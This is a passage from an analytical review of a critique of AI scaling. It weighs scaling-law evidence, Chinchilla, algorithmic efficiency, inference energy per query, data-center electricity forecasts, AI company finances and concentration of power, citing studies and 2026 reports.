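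Still, scaling-law experiments have a control that the critique's six plots lack. Researchers hold the method constant and change only the number of parameters or the amount of data or compute, which makes these experiments the most direct evidence that scale by itself improves prediction. The revised preprint cites neither of the best-known studies, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), a serious omission in a paper about whether scale drives performance. Discussing them would have required Varoquaux and colleagues to separate prediction error, which scale does reduce, from usefulness, where their doubts are stronger.

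### Chinchilla and the meaning of "bigger"

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who wants more parameters has to train on less data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It performed better than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which used about the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and trained on only 300 billion tokens.

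According to Gundlach and colleagues, later research traced the earlier advice to an incomplete parameter count, an unsuitable training setting, and experiments on models that were too small. They calculate that the better division reduces compute by less than a factor of ten over much of the range developers now use.

Chinchilla shows that "bigger" need not mean more parameters. Most of the critique's plots measure a model's size in memory, so Chinchilla would appear on them as a small model beating one four times its size, although both took the same amount of compute to train. Varoquaux and colleagues' own definition of scale includes data and compute, and by that definition Chinchilla's result is not evidence that smaller is better. *So far, bigger and bigger language models have proven more and more capable* describes a general trend of developers making models smaller but training them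 for longer. Users still benefit, since a model with fewer parameters is cheaper to run.

### Small gains over long tasks

Other researchers have worked on the same questions without writing a direct reply to the critique. One group questions whether a flattening benchmark score means that the value of scale is flattening too. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a model that completes each step of a task correctly with probability p. Its chance of completing t steps in a row is p multiplied by itself t times. The number of steps H that it can finish with probability s is therefore

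H = ln(s)/ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and raising the accuracy to 99.9% extends that to about 693 steps. This gain of less than one percentage point, barely visible on a plot of scores, lets the model do tasks ten times as long.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake. To see what happens in practice, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Almost all the models got the first step right, but larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. Even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

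Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in their context. Training models to reason before answering fixed this problem, but making them larger did not. DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer directly, while its reasoning version, R1, managed more than 100. That improvement came from a different training method and more compute at inference, with no increase in parameters.

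Compounding is a good argument against reading too much into a flat curve near the top of a benchmark, but the argument is weaker at lower accuracy. Raising accuracy per step from 60% to 65% extends the horizon only from about 1.4 steps to 1.6, and several of the curves in the critique level off far below 99%. Many applications, such as outlining organs in a scan, also don't involve long chains of steps.

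### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Research by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that scale and method are harder to separate than Varoquaux and colleagues assume. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed recent improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

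Gundlach and colleagues found a much larger gain in the move from LSTMs, an older network that reads text one piece at a time, to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The gain grew with scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, they attribute 88% of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing together. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

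If they are right, the choice between better methods and scale is partly a false one, because the best method of the past decade helps mainly at scale. Small laboratories would also have gained much less from algorithmic progress than the headline figure implied. This weakens the hope that efficiency will let them keep up, but it supports the complaint that recent progress has favored organizations with the most compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that models built on modest budgets will eventually catch up with the frontier, and that progress of this kind would not change that result.

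*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reading, that researchers may have found algorithms that favor large scale because they were scaling up. This fits the self-reinforcing loop that Varoquaux and colleagues describe, in which a field that rewards large experiments would tend to discover methods that need them. Historical data can't show what researchers would have found if they had spent the decade looking for methods that work best on small budgets.

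Sara Hooker makes the opposing case. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better, and in a later essay she announced the "slow death of scaling". According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, which summarizes that essay, her examples include newer models that beat much larger, older ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters.

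Hooker's examples are compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' results because "small" means different things in the two studies. A model with 8 billion parameters is more than 250 times the size of the largest that Gundlach and colleagues trained, so it may be big enough to benefit from methods that need scale. Hooker's comparisons also count parameters but not training data. They are good evidence that size alone doesn't make a model good, but they don't show that the newer methods would have worked as well at a much smaller scale.

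Capabilities at the frontier were still rising in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, so it is less affected when any single test saturates. Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and in November Epoch AI scored the newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. These scores are evidence against any claim that progress has stopped, but they don't show how much scale contributed, because developers changed their methods and data as well as their compute. If Fable 5.1 was one of the many Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, it came within two points of Astra with roughly a tenth of the training compute, or less.

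## What scaling costs and who gains control

Even where scaling improves a model, it requires more electricity, chips and money. Varoquaux and colleagues argue that this demand is unsustainable, that the business behind it is shaky, and that the expense gives a few companies control over AI. Most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and later figures support some of these claims much better than others.

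### Why efficiency may not save energy

Varoquaux and colleagues argue that more efficient chips and models may not reduce AI's total energy use, because of the rebound effect. Efficiency makes each use cheaper, so people use the technology more, and some of the saving disappears. If use grows enough, total consumption rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who wrote about coal in 1865. A tenfold cut in energy per query lowers the total only if people make fewer than ten times as many queries.

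Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker cite AlexNet's large gain in efficiency as an example of a rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads to greater total use. Later developers used more GPUs, and training a recent language model takes millions of GPU-hours. This sequence fits a rebound but doesn't establish one, since improving results also gave developers a reason to use more computing power.

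Varoquaux and colleagues next argue that inference comes to use more energy than training. They cite estimates that inference accounted for about a third of Meta's AI carbon footprint and 60% of Google's AI energy use. They add that the energy used for ChatGPT's inference would have overtaken that used for its training within a few weeks. They base this on *Power Hungry Processing*, in which Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) divided the training energy of four language models by the energy each used per query. A model with 560 million parameters would match its training energy after about 205 million queries, and one with 7 billion parameters after about 593 million.

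A service handling 10 million queries a day would reach those totals in 20 and 59 days. The break-even point rose with model size, and ChatGPT probably ran on a larger model than any of the four tested. The original wording, "a few weeks or months", is therefore safer than the critique's version.

### Specialized and general-purpose models

*Power Hungry Processing* is also the source for the claim that general-purpose models use more energy per query than specialized ones. Luccioni and colleagues ran 88 models on ten tasks, with three datasets per task. Eighty were specialized models, chosen by taking the eight most downloaded on Hugging Face for each task. The other eight were multi-purpose language models from the Flan-T5 and BLOOMz families, which they tested on text classification, question answering and summarization. They ran each model on 1,000 items from each dataset and repeated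 every run ten times.

The task made an enormous difference. Among the specialized models, classifying a text took 0.002 watt-hours (Wh) on average, generating a short text 0.047 Wh and generating an image 2.9 Wh. (A 10-watt bulb uses 1 Wh in six minutes.)

Multi-purpose models used more energy than specialized ones for the same job. A small specialized sentiment classifier emitted 0.32 grams of CO₂ per 1,000 queries, while BLOOMz-7B emitted 4.67 grams, about 15 times as much. In question answering, the gap ranged from about 3 times to more than 30 times. It was narrower in summarization, where specialized models also have to generate text. The abstract describes the difference as "orders of magnitude", which is more than most of these comparisons show.

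Parameter count affected energy use less than a critique of scale might suggest. The largest Flan-T5 model had 50 times as many parameters as the smallest but used only about three times the energy, and across all the specialized models, the type of task explained more of the variation in energy use than size did. This is mainly a reason not to use a text generator where a classifier would do, although the multi-purpose models were more accurate on average at classifying text.

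The absolute figures are probably higher than they would be for a commercial service. Luccioni and colleagues processed queries one at a time, while large services process many together, and their totals include the idle power of the other seven GPUs in the machine.

### Data-center electricity

Varoquaux and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, for the claim that electricity use by data centers and AI would double in two years and pass Japan's in 2026, at 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, or trillion watt-hours). The original forecast was more cautious. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024), which reproduces the agency's text, data centers, AI and cryptocurrencies used about 460 TWh in 2022, and demand from data centers "could double towards 2026", which would take four years rather than two. The IEA's range for 2026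 was 620 to 1,050 TWh, with a base case just above 800, so 1,000 TWh was close to the top of the range.

Actual growth has been slower than forecast. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026) put data-center consumption at 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh of electricity that the world used according to the agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Another year of growth at the 2025 rate of 17% would bring the total for 2026 to about 570 TWh. The older forecast also counted cryptocurrencies, but the gap is far too large for that to explain all of it.

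The IEA expected data centres to use 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, about 3% of world demand and slightly more than Japan uses today. In November, it raised the figure to roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). By that estimate, the critique placed this level of demand about four years too early. Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026) reports the agency's emissions projection.

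These shares are small worldwide but large in some places. The IEA expects data centers to account for almost half the growth in US electricity demand to 2030. "Unsustainable" is therefore too strong if it means the world can't supply the power, but more reasonable as a description of the growth rate, which local grids are struggling to match.

### Energy per query

Estimates of the energy behind a chatbot's answer have fallen sharply since 2023. In January 2024, S&P Global reported the IEA's figures of 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT request and 0.3 Wh for a Google search. *TokWatt* (2026), a database of AI energy use, lists later figures about a tenth as large as the early ones for ChatGPT. The best-documented figure comes from *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), in which Google measured its own Gemini service. A narrower method that counted only the active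 AI chips gave 0.10 Wh for the median text prompt. Including the other processors, memory, idle machines and data-center overhead gave 0.24 Wh.

Reasoning models, which generate long chains of text before they answer, differ from other models in energy use. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) lists benchmark measurements for both kinds.

| System | Energy per query | Basis |
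|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | About 3 Wh | Outside estimate |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | 0.34 Wh | Average stated by OpenAI's chief executive |
| Gemini, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh | Median measured by Google |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.21 Wh | Benchmark measurement |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 20.9 Wh | Benchmark measurement |

Median energy per query doesn't reflect how much energy the most demanding queries use. If 95 queries out of 100 take 0.24 Wh each and the other five take 20 Wh each, the median is still 0.24 Wh, but the average is 1.23 Wh and those five queries use about 80% of the energy. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) makes this criticism in its title.

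The newer figures weaken one of the critique's examples. Varoquaux and colleagues warned that moving web search to generative AI would significantly raise the environmental cost of everyday computing. The IEA now calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data centers' electricity use.

The rebound argument looks stronger than it did in 2024. According to the IEA, energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. If all that electricity had gone to tasks whose energy use fell tenfold, the number of tasks would have risen 15-fold. The number of active users only tripled, so most of the growth must have come from heavier use. The IEA points to video, reasoning and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much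 energy per query as simple text.

Some of this is not strictly a rebound. People use agents because models can now do the work, and they might have paid a higher price for it. But few could afford an agent that makes thousands of model calls at 2023 prices, so efficiency and new abilities probably raised consumption together.

### A forecast that training emissions would shrink

The 60% figure for Google's inference comes from a 2022 paper by David Patterson and colleagues, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. Varoquaux and colleagues cite the paper's figure but don't discuss the forecast in its title, which contradicts their own expectations.

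Patterson and colleagues expected total emissions from training to fall by 2030 if the whole field adopted Google's best practices: efficient model designs, specialized chips, large cloud data centers, and locations with clean electricity. Many developers adopted the first three but used the savings to train larger models. Training compute at the frontier has grown several-fold each year, much faster than hardware has improved, so emissions from the largest runs have almost certainly risen. Nobody publishes a world total for training, and 2030 is still some years away, but there is no sign yet that emissions are leveling off. The forecast also did not cover inference.

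### Prices and company finances

Varoquaux and colleagues say the price of a single query has been growing for two decades. But their plot shows the number of operations that notable models need per query, and each operation has become much cheaper. They also concede that a query costs less over time "for a given model size". In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) use a ninefold annual fall in the price of inference, the slowest of the estimates available to them. Companies may still spend more per query if customers keep choosing larger models or longer reasoning.

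The critique's doubts about the business rest on figures such as the $700,000 a day it cost to run ChatGPT in 2023 and OpenAI's estimated loss of $5 billion in 2024. By late 2026, demand was no longer in doubt. Fortune (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* that the company's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, though roughly unchanged in two months. But OpenAI was still far from profitable. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter alone, about twice the estimated loss for all of 2024.

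An operating loss includes training and research as well as inference, so the losses don't support the critique's claim that inference is to blame. The gross margins of 50–60% that it quotes for generative AI companies also count against that claim. They are low for software, but they mean that customers pay at least twice the direct cost of serving them. A company with such margins can lose money because it is spending heavily on its next model, and it could cut that spending if investors lost patience. The financial risk is still large. The IEA reports that data-center investment has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so the expansion depends on capital markets.

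### From expensive chips to concentrated power

Varoquaux and colleagues begin their argument about power with the scarcity of chips. When they wrote, Nvidia's leading chip cost up to $40,000, and large cloud providers had privileged access to the supply. Meta alone spent an estimated $18 billion on GPUs in 2024. Training a large model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so most other developers had to rent computers from the cloud providers.

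Much of the money that startups raise goes to cloud companies, up to 80–90% of it in early funding rounds. Three cloud companies also supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023. A cloud company that invests $100 million in a startup may get $80 million back in fees and keep its stake. Cloud companies and model developers can also compete with their own customers. The startup Jasper built a writing assistant on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI then launched ChatGPT, which did much the same thing.

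Capital spending by the largest technology companies grew to more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected it to rise another 75% in 2026. Five companies now spend more than the world invests in oil and gas production. A shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need will probably last until at least the end of 2027, which favors buyers who can order early and in bulk.

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker cite research by Besiroglu and colleagues, who found fewer academic-only teams working on topics that need a lot of compute. They also write that the field is shrinking "as measured by graduates remaining in academia", but the statistic they give is the share of new US computer science PhDs who specialized in AI, which rose from 10.2% in 2010 to 19.1% in 2021. That figure doesn't measure how many graduates stay in academia, so it doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still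 be true.

Finally, Varoquaux and colleagues argue that the need for revenue to pay for large systems drives decisions that affect everyone. One of their main examples is OpenAI, which softened its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024 and later formed a partnership with the defense company Anduril. They object that the public had no say in such changes. Their explanation is plausible, although companies with modest costs sell to armies too. They don't connect their other main example, an insurer that used an algorithm to deny patients care, to scale, and a small model can do the same kind of harm.

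### Data practices

Scaling also requires more data, and Varoquaux and colleagues argue that the largest datasets are too big for anyone to inspect properly. LAION-5B, for example, contains billions of captioned images. Birhane and colleagues found that problematic content grew disproportionately as the LAION datasets got larger, and Thiel found child sexual abuse material in them. Researchers could find these problems because LAION was public, so secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than size to inspecting companies' private datasets. The critique's argument that scaling encourages surveillance is weaker. Advertising provided about 80% of Google's revenue and 90% of Meta's in 2022, which gave both companies a reason to track people whether or not they were scaling up AI.

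### Whether developers with small budgets catch up

Gundlach and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about power from diminishing returns. In *Meek Models*, they compare a leading developer with a "meek" one that spends $1,000 on each training run indefinitely. Both benefit as hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. With compute C, the reducible part of a model's prediction error is

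1070/C^0.155

Both developers start with a reducible error of about 0.85. By this formula, the leader's advantage peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. It falls to 0.09 after ten years, although the leader is then spending more than 300,000 times as much, and to about 0.01 after 20 years. The advantage shrinks because both are approaching the same floor, and the leader has little error left to remove while the other developer continues to improve.

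The result depends heavily on the assumption that better algorithms help both developers equally. Gundlach's later research with Fogelson and others suggests that the most important algorithms help mainly at scale. In the extreme case where the small developer gains only from hardware, the formula gives an advantage that peaks at about 0.55 after nearly six years and is still about 0.49 after ten.

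Gundlach and colleagues' own data are mixed. The best models available at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have been catching up with the best models overall. But they call the evidence on training "inconclusive", and the gap looks constant or even growing when they use parameter count as a rough proxy for compute. The difference between using and training models matters for control, since a customer who rents a cheap model from a large company has access to AI but no say in how the company builds it.

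They also limit their claim to predicting a fixed body of text. Reinforcement learning can teach skills that the text doesn't contain, and a small advantage may decide who wins in competitive settings. They see risks as well as benefits in cheap access, because it could make dangerous abilities, such as help with designing biological weapons, available to many more people.

Varoquaux and colleagues argue both that scaling brings diminishing returns and that it entrenches the leading companies. These claims are in tension, because if returns diminish, extra spending should give the leaders less and less of an advantage. The claims are compatible if power comes mainly from things other than model quality. A rival with an equally good model still needs chips to serve millions of people and a way to reach customers who already use Microsoft's or Google's products. The critique mentions both compute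 and distribution, so Varoquaux and colleagues could give this answer. But it would make better models for small budgets only a partial remedy. Models that people can run on their own computers would reduce dependence on cloud companies, but control of customers and distribution is more a matter for competition law.

The gap between open and closed models in 2026 is a partial test of how large a lead computing power gives. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. Their developers have less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. So a large advantage in compute has not produced a long lead in published models.

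That gives some support for convergence, but these developers are large companies with far more money than a laboratory with $1,000. They may also depend on the leading companies' models. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quoted a US official who called distillation from American models the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several. The published gap may also understate the real one. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell.
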